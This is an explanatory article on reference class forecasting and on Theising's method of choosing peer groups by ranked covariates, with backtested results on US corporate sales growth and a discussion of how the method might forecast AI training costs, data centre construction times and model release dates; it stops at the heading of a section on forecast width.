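# Forecasting AI development costs and schedules from similar past projects: reference class forecasting with peer groups selected by covariates

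## What is reference class forecasting, and what would it predict about an AI project?

Reference class forecasting is a method of predicting how a project will turn out from the recorded outcomes of similar projects that have ended, called the reference class or peer group. The forecaster finds out what those projects cost or how long they took, and uses the spread of results as the range to expect, instead of trying to work out what might go wrong with the new project. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) first described the procedure. Transport planners later adopted it for roads and railways, and statisticians have since applied it to company sales, using an algorithm that picks the peer group by ranking past cases on measured characteristics (covariates). In principle, forecasters could also use it for large AI projects, which are expensive and whose budgets and schedules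 outsiders mostly have to guess.

### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, traced the idea to the 1970s, when he helped write a textbook for a high school course on judgment and decision making that Israel's Ministry of Education wanted. After a year, his team had an outline and a couple of chapters. He asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox replied that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated their team slightly below average. Fox's written estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. Until someone asked, he had not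 connected what he knew about other teams to his forecast for this one. The team carried on, the book took another eight years, and the ministry never used it.

The first answers came from the inside view, a forecast based on the details and plan of the case itself. The team knew how many chapters it had to write and how long two of them had taken. Fox's second answer came from the outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar cases.

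Kahneman and Tversky attributed the inside view's low estimates partly to the many ways a project can be delayed. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out, the weather holds, and so on. Each mishap is unlikely, but with ten independent hazards, each with a 5 percent chance, the probability of at least one is 40 percent. People judge such combinations poorly, and when they add a margin for slippage, they tend to stay too close to their first estimate. Kahneman and Tversky called this tendency to underestimate time and cost the "planning fallacy" and noted that it persists even when underestimates are penalized.

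The curriculum story illustrates the outside view but is very weak evidence for it. The data were one man's recollections, and Kahneman himself called the accuracy of Fox's forecast "surely a fluke". Kahneman claimed only that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies, and sometimes shows that the plan is far from it. He treated the class result as the best prediction for someone who knows only what kind of case it is, and as a baseline for adjustments.

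### How far to adjust: the five-step correction

The 1977 report, which came out as a book chapter in 1979, contains a rule for combining the baseline with an expert's knowledge of the case. Kahneman and Tversky set it out in five steps:

1. Choose a reference class of cases with known outcomes.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in the class, or at least its average and its spread.
3. Ask the expert for an intuitive estimate from the details of the case at hand.
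4. Assess how well estimates of this sort predict outcomes, as a correlation ρ (rho) between 0 and 1.
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average, by more the lower ρ is.

The last step has a formula:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

If the expert's impressions bear no relation to results, ρ is 0 and the forecast is the class average. If they predict results perfectly, ρ is 1 and the forecast is the expert's own estimate. In most cases, both ρ and the forecast fall between these extremes.

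In their example, a publisher expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, in a category where the average book sells 4,000. Ideally, the publisher would calculate ρ from past predictions and actual sales. Without those records, he can estimate how often he would correctly pick which of two manuscripts will sell more. If he would be right 80 percent of the time, a rough estimate of ρ is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is then 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

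A similar rule sets the width of the forecast range, and knowing a good deal about a case narrows that range much less than one might expect. Under standard assumptions (a linear relation and normal distributions), the range for the single case is the range for the whole class multiplied by √(1 − ρ²). If ρ is 0.6, the publisher can narrow the class range by a fifth. If ρ is 0.4, he can narrow it by only 8 percent, which many of Kahneman and Tversky's students found hard to believe.

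The two psychologists offered all this as a suggestion for better practice and said that nobody had yet evaluated it systematically. They also addressed an objection that bears on AI, that a forecaster who always moves towards the average will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. They replied that trying to catch the few exceptions means wrongly labelling many ordinary cases as exceptional, which usually does more harm than missing the exceptions. Their reply is sound as long as new cases come from much the same range as old ones. But where outcomes climb from year to year, the next case may well lie outside the old range without being exceptional.

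### Forecasting an outcome or forecasting an overrun

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large construction projects, turned the procedure into a tool for planners. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) gives three steps. The forecaster first identifies a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistical analysis but narrow enough for a fair comparison. She then establishes the probability distribution of their results and compares the new project with that distribution to find its most likely outcome. These steps omit the separate assessment of the expert's skill, although Flyvbjerg allowed planners a smaller correction if they could show that they estimate costs significantly better than their predecessors.

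The other change is in the quantity to forecast. Kahneman and Tversky's publisher wanted a number of copies. Flyvbjerg's distributions contain overruns, where

overrun = actual cost ÷ estimated cost − 1

and the estimate is the budget at the moment of the decision to build. If 80 percent of past road projects had overruns of 32 percent or less, a promoter who will accept a one in five risk of overspending adds 32 percent to the budget, so that £100 million becomes £132 million. Flyvbjerg's term for the added percentage is an uplift.

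The forecast still uses the inside view, because the £100 million comes from the project's own engineers. The reference class only supplies a correction for how wrong engineers' budgets have tended to be. That correction covers both honest optimism and what Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate underestimating of costs to win approval, because both contribute to the gap between budgeted and actual cost.

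*Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024) forecasts the level of a firm's sales growth rather than an overrun, so it needs no plan, budget or target. The forecast distribution is the empirical distribution of later growth rates in at least 20 past cases of similar firms. If sales shrank in a quarter of those cases, the forecast gives the firm a one in four chance of shrinking sales.

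Kahneman and Tversky observed that development projects in different technologies are easier to compare by percentage overrun than by absolute cost. The people who planned a tunnel and a computer system may have been unrealistic to a similar degree, even if the projects' costs are not comparable. An overrun forecast can therefore draw on a wider class of projects, which is useful in a young field with few close precedents. A level forecast needs more closely related projects, but it requires only their outcomes, not their original estimates.

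### The reference class problem

Both types depend on the choice of class, which has no obvious right answer. Theising traces this difficulty, which philosophers call the reference class problem, to the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, and the term "reference class" to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Venn asked how long a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis) would live. The man belongs to the classes of humans, males, Englishmen aged at least fifty, and people with consumption. These classes have different death rates, so each gives a different forecast for him.

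The narrowest possible reference class is not always the best one. Books by the same author look like the natural comparison for predicting a new novel's sales, but there may be so few of them that the new novel's sales fall outside their range. The class of all hardcover novels offers plenty of data, but about books that have little in common with the new one. For their own example, Kahneman and Tversky leaned towards a class of intermediate breadth, books on the same topic.

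The choice of reference class can change a budget considerably. In Flyvbjerg's scheme, a guided bus on wheels counts as a road project and a guided bus on tracks counts as rail. For an even chance of staying within budget, the uplift is 15 percent for road and 40 percent for rail. A planner with a £100 million busway would budget £115 million or £140 million, depending on how she classified it.

Flyvbjerg conceded that precedents are harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that it is difficult to identify a reference class for the cost of developing a novel product or the time it takes to reach the market. An AI model is such a product. Its reference class might be the same company's earlier models, every company's models from the past two years, large computing projects in general, or industrial research programmes.

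### What there is to forecast in AI

The three quantities that matter here are the budget for training a model, the date a data centre is complete, and the date a company releases a model.

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. In a training run, a computer program starts with weights that produce nonsense and adjusts them in tiny steps, over a vast number of examples, until the output is useful. A frontier training run produces a model among the most capable of its day and uses a great many specialised chips for months. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the three low figures gives about $130 million, and multiplying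 the three high ones gives about $1.2 billion. The true cost is unlikely to be near either end, because all three quantities would have to be near the low end of their ranges or all three near the high end.

Often outsiders do not know the number of chips or days and start instead from the number of arithmetic operations in the run:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

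The "recorded outcome" of a training run is thus frequently an estimate, with an error of its own.

These sums cover only the final training run, which produces the weights of the released model. Before that run, companies run smaller trials, generate artificial training data and train whole models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, calculated the share of research computing expenditure that went to final runs at the three companies with usable figures. It was 9.6 percent at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, the last two both Chinese companies. If these company-wide shares held for a single model, a final run of $100 million would imply total computing costs of about $440 million to just over $1 billion. Development cost is higher still because it includes research staff salaries.

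A forecaster also can't assume that the computation used for a model's final training run and the total used to develop it rise and fall together. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less computation for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, but probably used more in total to develop GPT-5, including experiments. The direction of the trend in a peer group would therefore have depended on whether it was made up of final runs or whole development programmes.

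For all three quantities an overrun forecast requires a matching pair of records for every past case, and a plan for the new one:

| Quantity | Plan on record | Outcome on record |
|---|---|---|
| Training budget | Sum approved before the run began | Sum spent on that run |
| Data centre completion | Opening date set when construction began | Date on which the site opened |
| Model release | Release date announced in advance | Date on which users got access |

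Suppose a developer plans to build a data centre in 20 months and takes 25. The overrun is 25 ÷ 20 − 1, or 25 percent. Calculating it requires both figures, because the planned time alone doesn't show how long construction took. The actual time alone can still be added to a class of construction times, but it doesn't show how far to trust the next developer's schedule.

Forecasters rarely have both a planned budget and an actual cost for the same training run. GPT-4.5's cost has been estimated, for example, but OpenAI has published no budget for it. The plans that do exist are for whole companies. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from the filing for Anthropic's share sale. These sums cover experiments and serving customers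 as well as training, so they can't be compared with the cost of a particular run. A forecaster who has only actual costs can still predict the cost of a new project if she has a defensible way to decide which past cases are similar.

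## How are peer groups chosen by ranking covariates?

Forecasters can defend their choice of similar cases by showing that the same way of choosing would have produced good forecasts in the past. *Reference class selection in similarity‐based forecasting of corporate sales growth* (Theising, Wied and Ziggel, 2023) presents a method based on this idea that uses one covariate at a time. Theising later extended it to several covariates at once.

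The method ranks both past cases and covariates. To find a company's peers, the forecaster ranks past cases by a covariate, such as profit margin, and takes those closest to the company in the ranking. To test whether profit margin is a good covariate, she uses it to choose peers for thousands of forecasts for past years, then scores those forecasts against what happened. She does the same for the other covariates and ranks them all by score. She has to rank the cases again for every new company, but she needs to rank the covariates only once for each kind of forecast.

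This is a practical answer to the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the problem is not really a problem, because people construct probabilities, and different classes naturally lead to different ones. But a forecaster still has to use some class and needs a reason to prefer it. For Theising, that reason is forecasting performance, which depends on the task. The best peers for predicting a company's growth over one year may be poor ones for predicting it over ten.

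### Which past cases are candidates

Each candidate is a company in a particular year. Its covariates come from that year, and its outcome comes from h years later, where h is the forecast horizon. The forecaster takes candidates from a window of w past years, which for a forecast made in year t runs from year t − h − w + 1 to year t − h.

For a three-year forecast made in 2018 with a ten-year window, the candidates are companies as they stood in each year from 2006 to 2015. The window ends in 2015 because three-year results starting from 2016 would require 2019 sales, which aren't yet known in 2018.

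Theising tried windows of 5, 10, 20 and 30 years. In one example, he forecast the one-year sales growth of the manufacturer 3M from 2018. His database held 271,548 company-years from before 2018. Of these, 109,792 fell within a 30-year window and had all the necessary figures, and the algorithm chose 1,074 of them as 3M's peers.

Those 1,074 cases contain less information than 1,074 independent cases would, because the same company can appear several times, once for each year, and companies from the same year went through the same boom or recession. The selection rule also doesn't exclude the target company's own past.

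Theising's minimum of 20 peers is a rule of thumb. With 20 peers, each one accounts for 5 percent of the forecast distribution, so the forecast is too coarse to separate a 1 percent risk from a 4 percent risk.

### Neighbours on one covariate

With a single covariate, the forecaster ranks the candidates and the target together from lowest to highest, then keeps a fixed fraction c of the candidates, choosing those ranked closest to the target. Theising tried 1, 2.5 and 5 percent for c.

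Suppose there are 10,000 candidates and c is 5 percent. A target in the middle of the order gets the 250 candidates just below it and the 250 just above. A target among the top 2.5 percent does not have 250 candidates above it, so it gets the top 500. Likewise, a target among the bottom 2.5 percent gets the bottom 500.

To write this as a formula, let F(x) be the share of candidates whose value is x or less. Away from the ends of the order, candidate j is a peer if

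|F(x of the target) − F(x of candidate j)| ≤ c ÷ 2

Theising's paper prints the inverse of F here, but the rule works only with F itself, which converts a value into its position in the ranking.

The fraction c and the minimum group size determine how much data the method needs. A group of 20 requires 400 candidates if c is 5 percent and 2,000 if c is 1 percent.

Forecasters use ranks because company data contain extreme values. In the American data that Theising used, the median one-year sales growth is about 5 percent, but the mean is about 116 percent because a few companies grew enormously. A few such values can dominate any calculation that uses the raw numbers. Ranks also put all covariates on the same scale, so the forecaster can compare a difference in total assets with a difference in profit margin.

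However, ranks omit the size of the gaps between projects. A target larger than every past case gets the same peers whether it is 10 percent larger than the previous record or ten times larger. This is rare for company sales, but developers of frontier AI often plan projects larger than any before.

### Neighbours on several covariates

Theising proposes three rules for combining covariates. The first is least absolute rank deviation, or LARD. The forecaster adds up each candidate's rank deviations on all the covariates, ignoring their signs, and keeps the fraction c of candidates with the smallest totals. Theising adapted this rule from *Stick to the Fundamentals and Discover Your Peers* (Knudsen, Kold and Plenborg, 2017), which used a sum of rank differences to find comparable companies for valuing shares.

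The other two rules begin with a separate peer group for each covariate. Under the union rule, a candidate is a peer if it belongs to at least one of these groups, while under the intersection rule it must belong to all of them. On a chart of the ranks on two covariates, with the target in the middle, the LARD peers fill a diamond, the intersection peers a square and the union peers a cross.

Union tends to produce groups that are too large, and intersection groups that are too small. Theising therefore offers an optional size correction for each. With κ (kappa) covariates, the fraction for each separate group becomes

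- c ÷ κ for union
- c × κ for intersection, but never more than 0.25.

For 3M, Theising took the union of three groups, one for each variable, and set c to 1 percent, so each group contained about 0.33 percent of the candidates. The union contained 0.98 percent of them, which means the three groups hardly overlapped.

The correction for intersection can still leave too few peers. With 10,000 candidates, two unrelated covariates and a c of 1 percent, each separate group has 100 members, and on average only one candidate belongs to both. The correction doubles each group to 200, which raises the expected overlap to four, still below the minimum of 20. With a c of 5 percent, it raises the expected overlap from 25 to 100. Groups based on related covariates overlap more, but intersecting many groups still requires a very large candidate set.

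Union handles incomplete records better than LARD and intersection, which need every covariate for every candidate. Under union, a candidate with no recorded profit margin can still qualify through its past sales growth.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer with seven years' experience of building data centres is about to start one with a capacity of 100 megawatts (MW). The forecaster has records of only eight finished sites, which is well below the minimum but keeps the arithmetic short. The table gives each value with its rank in brackets. The ranks run from 1 to 9 because they include the target.

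| Site | Power, MW | Developer's experience, years | Rank deviations | Total | Months to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 100 (5) | 7 (5) | | | unknown |
| A | 90 (4) | 8 (6) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 18 |
| B | 110 (6) | 1 (1) | 1 and 4 | 5 | 30 |
| C | 900 (9) | 6 (4) | 4 and 1 | 5 | 36 |
| D | 150 (7) | 4 (3) | 2 and 2 | 4 | 22 |
| E | 60 (3) | 14 (8) | 2 and 3 | 5 | 16 |
| F | 35 (2) | 10 (7) | 3 and 2 | 5 | 14 |
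| G | 300 (8) | 20 (9) | 3 and 4 | 7 | 20 |
| H | 20 (1) | 2 (2) | 4 and 3 | 7 | 15 |

Let c be one quarter, so that the forecaster keeps two of the eight candidates in each ranking, and leave out the size corrections.

LARD selects A and D, which have the lowest totals. The other two rules use the nearest sites on each covariate, which are A and B for power and A and C for experience. Union selects A, B and C, and intersection selects only A.

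D is a peer only under LARD, because it is fairly close to the target on both covariates but is not one of the two closest on either. B and C are peers only under union. B is almost the same size as the target, but its developer was a beginner. C's developer had similar experience to the target's, but the project is nine times as large as the target.

The choice of rule changes the forecast. Two of the three union peers took more than 24 months, so the union forecast puts the chance of taking that long at two in three. None of the peers chosen by LARD or intersection took that long, so both of those forecasts put the chance at zero. Among all eight sites, one in four took that long.

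Ranking also limits the influence of extreme values. In the table, C is 800 MW from the target and H is only 80 MW away, but both have a rank deviation of 4 on power. If the forecaster instead added the raw differences in megawatts and years, the choice of peers would depend almost entirely on power, because its numbers are larger.

### Reducing many covariates to a few

A company database can hold dozens of covariates, and many of them measure nearly the same thing. Total assets, sales and shareholder equity all reflect a company's size. If LARD uses all three alongside profit margin, it unintentionally gives size about three times as much weight as profitability.

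Principal component analysis (PCA) deals with this overlap by replacing the covariates with a smaller number of new variables, called principal components, each a weighted sum of the original covariates. If the past companies are plotted as points, with an axis for each covariate, the first component is the direction in which the points are most spread out. The second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. If the points vary little beyond the first two or three directions, a company's position along those directions describes it almost completely, and the analyst can drop the rest.

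With two covariates, the calculation is short. Rescale assets and sales so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and suppose their correlation is 0.8. The first component is

(assets + sales) ÷ √2

which is a measure of overall size. Its variance is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, out of a total of 2, so it contains 90 percent of the variation in the two covariates. The second component is

(assets − sales) ÷ √2

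and indicates whether a company has a lot of assets for its sales. Its variance is only 0.2. An analyst who drops it replaces two covariates with one and loses 10 percent of the variation.

*Statistical Methods for Large Financial Data Sets* (Theising, 2024), a doctoral dissertation, sets out the calculation for any number of covariates. The analyst rescales each covariate as above and calculates the correlation matrix. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the directions of the components and provide the weights. She applies the same weights to the target, ranks the candidates on each component, and then uses LARD, union or intersection as before, with components in place of covariates. PCA has to come before the ranking because the rank deviations would otherwise count the overlap between covariates several times.

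Extreme values can distort PCA as well. Theising therefore also tried converting the covariates to ranks, taking their fifth roots, or trimming the top and bottom 2.5 percent of each before the analysis. He tried keeping a fixed number of components (two or three) and choosing the number with rules based on variance, such as keeping enough to explain 75 or 90 percent of it.

PCA needs every covariate for every candidate, so union can no longer use incomplete records. PCA also bases the weights only on how the covariates vary among themselves, not on how they relate to the outcome. The covariate that best predicts growth might therefore have little influence on the main components, and the forecaster has to test the forecasts to find out.

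### Why not use industries or clusters?

Analysts commonly choose a company's peers from its own industry, assuming that companies in the same industry have similar prospects. American companies have a standard industrial classification code. Its first two digits divide Theising's data into 63 groups, and its first three divide it into 250. In a 2015 scheme for the bank Credit Suisse, Mauboussin and Callahan instead sorted companies by sales into ten equal groups, with an eleventh for the largest 1 percent.

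Fixed groups can exclude some of a target's closest peers when the target is near the edge of its group. For example, a company at the 39th percentile of sales, in a group covering the 30th to 40th percentiles, is compared with companies at the 31st percentile but not with those at the 41st, which are closer to it. Clustering algorithms, which group cases by finding dense regions in the data, have the same drawback. Theising and colleagues illustrated it with simulated data in which a point at the edge of one cluster was closer to points in the next cluster than to most of its own. Choosing neighbours separately for each target avoids the problem, because the target is in the middle of its group unless it lies near either end of the range.

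An industry code also doesn't directly measure a company's growth or profitability. Knudsen and colleagues found that peers chosen by rank differences gave significantly more accurate valuations than peers from the same industry. *Optimal equity valuation using multiples* (2022) found only that ten companies chosen for their similar growth rates produced valuations as accurate, on average, as all the companies in an industry. Both studies estimated single values, though. Ten companies may be enough to estimate an average but are too few to show how likely an extreme outcome is.

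Clusters may work better than neighbours when cases form natural groups, because selecting a fixed fraction of cases can include some from outside the group. Theising gives the example of a target with only 20 very similar cases, for which the algorithm selects 25 and so adds five less informative ones.

### Scoring the forecasts

To compare covariates, the forecaster needs to measure how good the resulting forecasts are. Each forecast is a distribution, but the outcome is one number. If a forecast gives a 30 percent chance that sales will shrink, and they do, the forecaster can't tell from that case alone whether 30 percent was right. With a large set of forecasts, the forecaster can test them using a calculation called the probability integral transform.

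For each past case, the forecaster selects peers using only information available at the time. She then looks up the actual outcome and calculates

p = number of peers with an outcome no higher than the actual one ÷ number of peers

If 150 of a company's 200 peers grew no faster than it did, p is 0.75. An outcome at the median of the forecast gives a p of 0.5, and one at the 90th percentile gives 0.9 (*Combining Multivariate Density Forecasts Using Predictive Criteria*, 2008).

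If the forecasts are right, the values of p should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. By definition, an outcome has a 10 percent chance of falling below the 10th percentile of its true distribution, a 20 percent chance of falling below the 20th, and so on. Over many forecasts, 10 percent of the p values should therefore be below 0.1, and 20 percent below 0.2. In symbols, if Y is the outcome and F its true distribution function, then for any u between 0 and 1

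P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = u

An uneven spread of values shows how the forecasts were off. Too many low values mean outcomes were lower than the forecasts implied. Too many values near both 0 and 1 mean the forecasts were too narrow.

Theising summarises the departures in a single score. He takes the values of p from all the forecasts and finds nine of their quantiles, at the 1, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90, 95 and 99 percent levels. With an even spread, the 25 percent quantile would be 0.25, the 50 percent quantile 0.50, and so on. The score is the sum of the nine absolute differences. Here is an invented set of results:

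| Level | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile of p | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Difference | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |

The differences add up to 0.235, an average of 2.6 percentage points per level. A perfect total is 0, and the worst possible is 4.5, which would require every outcome to be lower than all its peers' outcomes, or every outcome to be at least as high as all of them. Half of the outcomes fell at or below the 44th percentile of their forecasts, so the forecasts were somewhat too high.

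Theising chose these levels to emphasise the tails of the distribution, and six of the nine are at or beyond the 10th or 90th percentile. But the score gives little weight to one important kind of error. If the forecasts are too narrow and far more than 1 percent of outcomes fall below every peer, the 1 percent quantile drops to 0, which adds only 0.01 to the score. An error at the median can add as much as 0.5. Someone setting a contingency budget should therefore look at the upper levels separately.

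Theising compared the sizes of the departures from an even spread, rather than using the usual test of whether they could be due to chance. He made between 100,000 and 300,000 forecasts for each combination, so even a trivial departure is statistically significant. Alongside his own score, he reported two standard statistics, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Cramér–von Mises, which compare the whole distribution of p with an even spread.

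### Calibrated forecasts can still be poor

A low score shows that forecasts are well calibrated on the whole, but they may still be too wide to be useful. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, showed this with simulated weather forecasters. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a number representing the current state of the atmosphere, and then an outcome that depended partly on it. An ideal forecaster knew the current state and gave the correct distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignored the current state and always gave the long-run distribution, which was 41 percent wider. The values of p were spread evenly for both forecasters.

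Choosing peers at random would pass the same test. If conditions never changed, a forecaster could group companies by the first letter of their names and the p values would still be evenly spread, because each group would be a random sample of all companies. Her forecasts would be calibrated but would hardly distinguish a booming company from a failing one. Similarly, a forecast that a training run will cost between $10 million and $1 billion could be perfectly calibrated but too wide to be much use for setting a budget.

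Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Another simulated forecaster randomly assigned each forecast to one of three students. One student's forecasts were too high, another's were too low and the third's were too wide, yet the combined p values looked almost perfectly even. Peer groups might be too optimistic for small companies and too pessimistic for large ones even if the overall score looks good. Forecasters can check for this by calculating the score separately for each type of case.

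Gneiting and colleagues recommend looking for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated, and using proper scoring rules, which penalise both poor calibration and unnecessary width. Theising mainly wanted to know whether calibrated forecasts of sales growth were possible at all, and did not try to make them as sharp as possible. Proper scoring rules also require every method to forecast the same cases. More than half the records in his data lacked a figure for ten-year past growth, so keeping only the complete records would have left him mostly with companies that had survived for a long time.

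### Searching for the best covariates

Theising had 27 numerical covariates, including assets, profit margin, stock market ratios, and changes in sales and margin over the previous one to ten years. These can form more than 134 million different sets. Each set also allows 60 versions of the algorithm, from four windows, three values of c and five ways of combining covariates (LARD, and union and intersection with or without the size correction). Testing everything was impractical, so he used forward selection, which builds up a set one covariate at a time:

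1. Score each covariate on its own and keep the best three.
2. Combine each of these with every remaining covariate, score all the pairs in all 60 versions, and keep the best three pairs.
3. Add a third covariate to each of these pairs in the same way, and continue with larger sets.
4. Stop when adding another covariate no longer improves the score.

He ran the search for forecasts of one, three, five and ten years. When the score for one horizon stopped improving, he continued in case a larger set did better. He stopped at six covariates, when none of the four scores improved. Keeping three sets at each stage, instead of one, reduces the risk of missing a good combination but doesn't remove it, since two covariates may be useful together even if each performs badly alone.

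He also tested all 127 combinations of the seven covariates that describe a company's current state and applied PCA to 31 larger sets. He scored 67,420 combinations for each horizon, including simpler methods for comparison.

Choosing the best of so many combinations makes the winner look better than it is. Every forecast in the test used only earlier data, but Theising picked the winning combination after seeing results from the whole period up to 2019, so a forecaster in 1990 could not have known which one would win. Some of the winner's advantage may be luck, and Theising notes that he did not establish whether the differences between scores are statistically significant. A stricter test would choose the covariates using the earlier decades and score them only on the later ones.

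### The two assumptions

The method assumes that covariates are linked to outcomes and that this link has two properties. The forecaster does not need to write an equation for the link.

One assumption is that cases with similar covariates have similar distributions of outcomes. This can fail at a threshold. If a 100 MW data centre can use an existing grid connection but a 110 MW one needs a new power line, the two may be neighbours in every ranking and still take very different times to build. Adding a covariate for the type of grid connection would help if the forecaster knew it mattered and the records included it.

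The other assumption, which statisticians call stationarity, is that the relationship between covariates and outcomes stays the same over time, even if the outcomes themselves change. If data centres doubled in average size and took longer to build, the assumption would still hold as long as build times for a given size stayed the same. A fall in chip prices would violate it for training costs, because a run with the same number of operations would become cheaper and a forecast based on its past neighbours would be too high.

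The window is the method's main protection against such changes. A short window makes it more plausible that the link between covariates and outcomes is stable, but it leaves fewer candidates, so the forecaster must accept a smaller peer group or less similar peers. Theising could shorten the window to five years and still fill his groups because he had tens of thousands of company-years of data. Forecasters of AI projects have far fewer cases, and the link may change within a year or two.

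## How well do such peer groups predict sales growth, including that of AI companies?

Theising and colleagues, and later Theising alone, tested their peer groups on the same dataset of 303,628 annual observations of 21,808 American companies between 1950 and 2019. In both studies, they left out financial and property companies, adjusted sales for inflation, and made forecasts over one, three, five and ten years.

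Sales growth is hard to forecast because it varies widely. Over one year, the median company in these records grew by about 5 percent, but one in 40 lost at least 60 percent of its sales and one in 40 at least tripled them. Average annual growth varies less over longer periods. Over ten years, it was between −24 and +36 percent for 95 percent of companies.

### Calibration at one year and at ten

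Theising's score adds up the errors at nine levels of the forecast distribution, so dividing it by nine gives the average error in percentage points. The table lists the best result of each type at each horizon.

| Peer group | Score, 1 year | Average error, 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several covariates, with PCA | 0.0045 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Several covariates, without PCA | 0.0065 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
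| One covariate | 0.0157 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| All companies | 0.0454 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 1.59 | 3.16 |
| Companies of similar size | 0.0516 | 0.57 | 1.14 | 1.78 | 2.52 |
| Companies in the same industry | 0.0653 | 0.73 | 1.58 | 2.37 | 2.85 |

Compared with the best single covariate, the best combination cut the error by 71 percent at one year, 50 percent at three, 44 percent at five and 38 percent at ten. But the one-year error fell only from 0.17 to 0.05 percentage points, a difference too small to matter to anyone setting a budget. Even the group of all companies, which gives every company the same forecast in a given year, was off by only half a percentage point. Calibration over one year is easy to achieve, so a good one-year score is little evidence that the peers were well chosen.

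The choice of peers matters more at ten years. A forecaster who used all companies would have been off by about 3 points at a typical level, compared with 0.5 using the best single covariate and 0.3 using the best combination. Most of the improvement came from choosing peers by one good covariate.

The size groups come from Mauboussin and Callahan, who did not test them as forecasts. For forecasts up to five years ahead, both the size groups and the industry groups were less well calibrated than a single group of all companies. Theising connects the poor result for size with Gibrat's law, the proposition that a company's growth rate does not depend on its size. For industries, he cites evidence that growth rates have similar distributions in very different kinds of company.

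The ten-year results rest on less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. Because the records begin in 1950 and the method uses a 30-year window, the first possible ten-year forecast dates from 1989. The last dates from 2009. The outcomes therefore cover only three non-overlapping decades, and all companies in a decade go through the same booms and recessions.

Luck may also explain part of the ranking, because Theising tried far more versions of some types of peer group than of others. At each horizon, there were 37,200 combinations with PCA, 324 with a single covariate and four with all companies (one for each window). The best of 37,200 attempts will tend to look better than the best of 324 even if neither method is superior. The first three rows of the table come in the same order at every horizon, which is some evidence for that order, but the four horizons share the same companies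 and most of the same years, so they are far from independent tests.

The results leave out companies that go bankrupt or merge into another company before the end of the forecast horizon, because a backtest needs their sales at that point. Theising and colleagues put the survival rate at 97 percent after one year, 90 percent after three, 76 percent after five and 48 percent after ten. The peers are survivors too, so a ten-year forecast gives the growth to expect if the company is still filing accounts in ten years. It doesn't estimate the risk that the company disappears, which a lender would mostly want to know.

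### Which covariates worked

Past changes in operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of sales) were the best single covariate at every horizon. The change over the previous six years worked best for one-year forecasts, and the change over the previous ten worked best for five-year forecasts. A covariate that requires ten years of accounts might look good only because it restricts the test to long-lived companies, so Theising and colleagues repeated the comparison on the observations for which the best covariate was available. Margin changes still came first.

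They suggest that a rising margin reflects a strong market position, which should also help sales. But a large margin change in either direction affected the spread of the forecast more than its median. Among the peers of a company in the middle of the 2018 ranking on six-year margin change, median sales growth over the next year was 3.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. For a company at the 90th percentile, the median was only a little higher, at 4.7 percent, but the standard deviation was more than twice as large, at 29 points. At the 10th percentile, the median was about zero and the standard deviation was 27 points.

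Without PCA, adding covariates helped only up to a point. The best combinations had two to five covariates, mostly past margin changes and past sales growth. When Theising combined all the current figures with a long list of past ones, the error was 1.7 to 3.7 times that of the best single covariate. With PCA, similar lists produced the best results overall. They also needed only 23 to 35 years of data, compared with 36 to 40 for the best single covariates.

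A forecaster in a young field has far less than 23 years of data, but this hardly mattered for one-year forecasts. Two stock market covariates, the ratio of share price to earnings and beta (how strongly a share moves with the market), scored 0.0158 with candidates from only the past five years. This was practically the same as the best single covariate with a 30-year window. For ten-year forecasts, the best five-year window had an average error of 0.65 points, about twice that of the best 30-year window. With a single covariate and a five-year window, the error was 3.3 points, slightly worse than using all companies.

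The best combination at every horizon used the union rule, which accepts a company that is close to the target on any one component. Theising takes this as support for the outside view, since a broad comparison did better than searching for cases that match in every respect. But the margin was sometimes tiny. At the five-year horizon, union scored 0.0179 and LARD, which adds up the rank differences, scored 0.0186. With windows of five or ten years, the strictest rule, intersection, did best at both the five- and ten-year horizons. The score may also have unfairly favoured union, because it does not penalise wide forecasts and union's more varied groups tend to produce them.

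### How wide are the forecasts?
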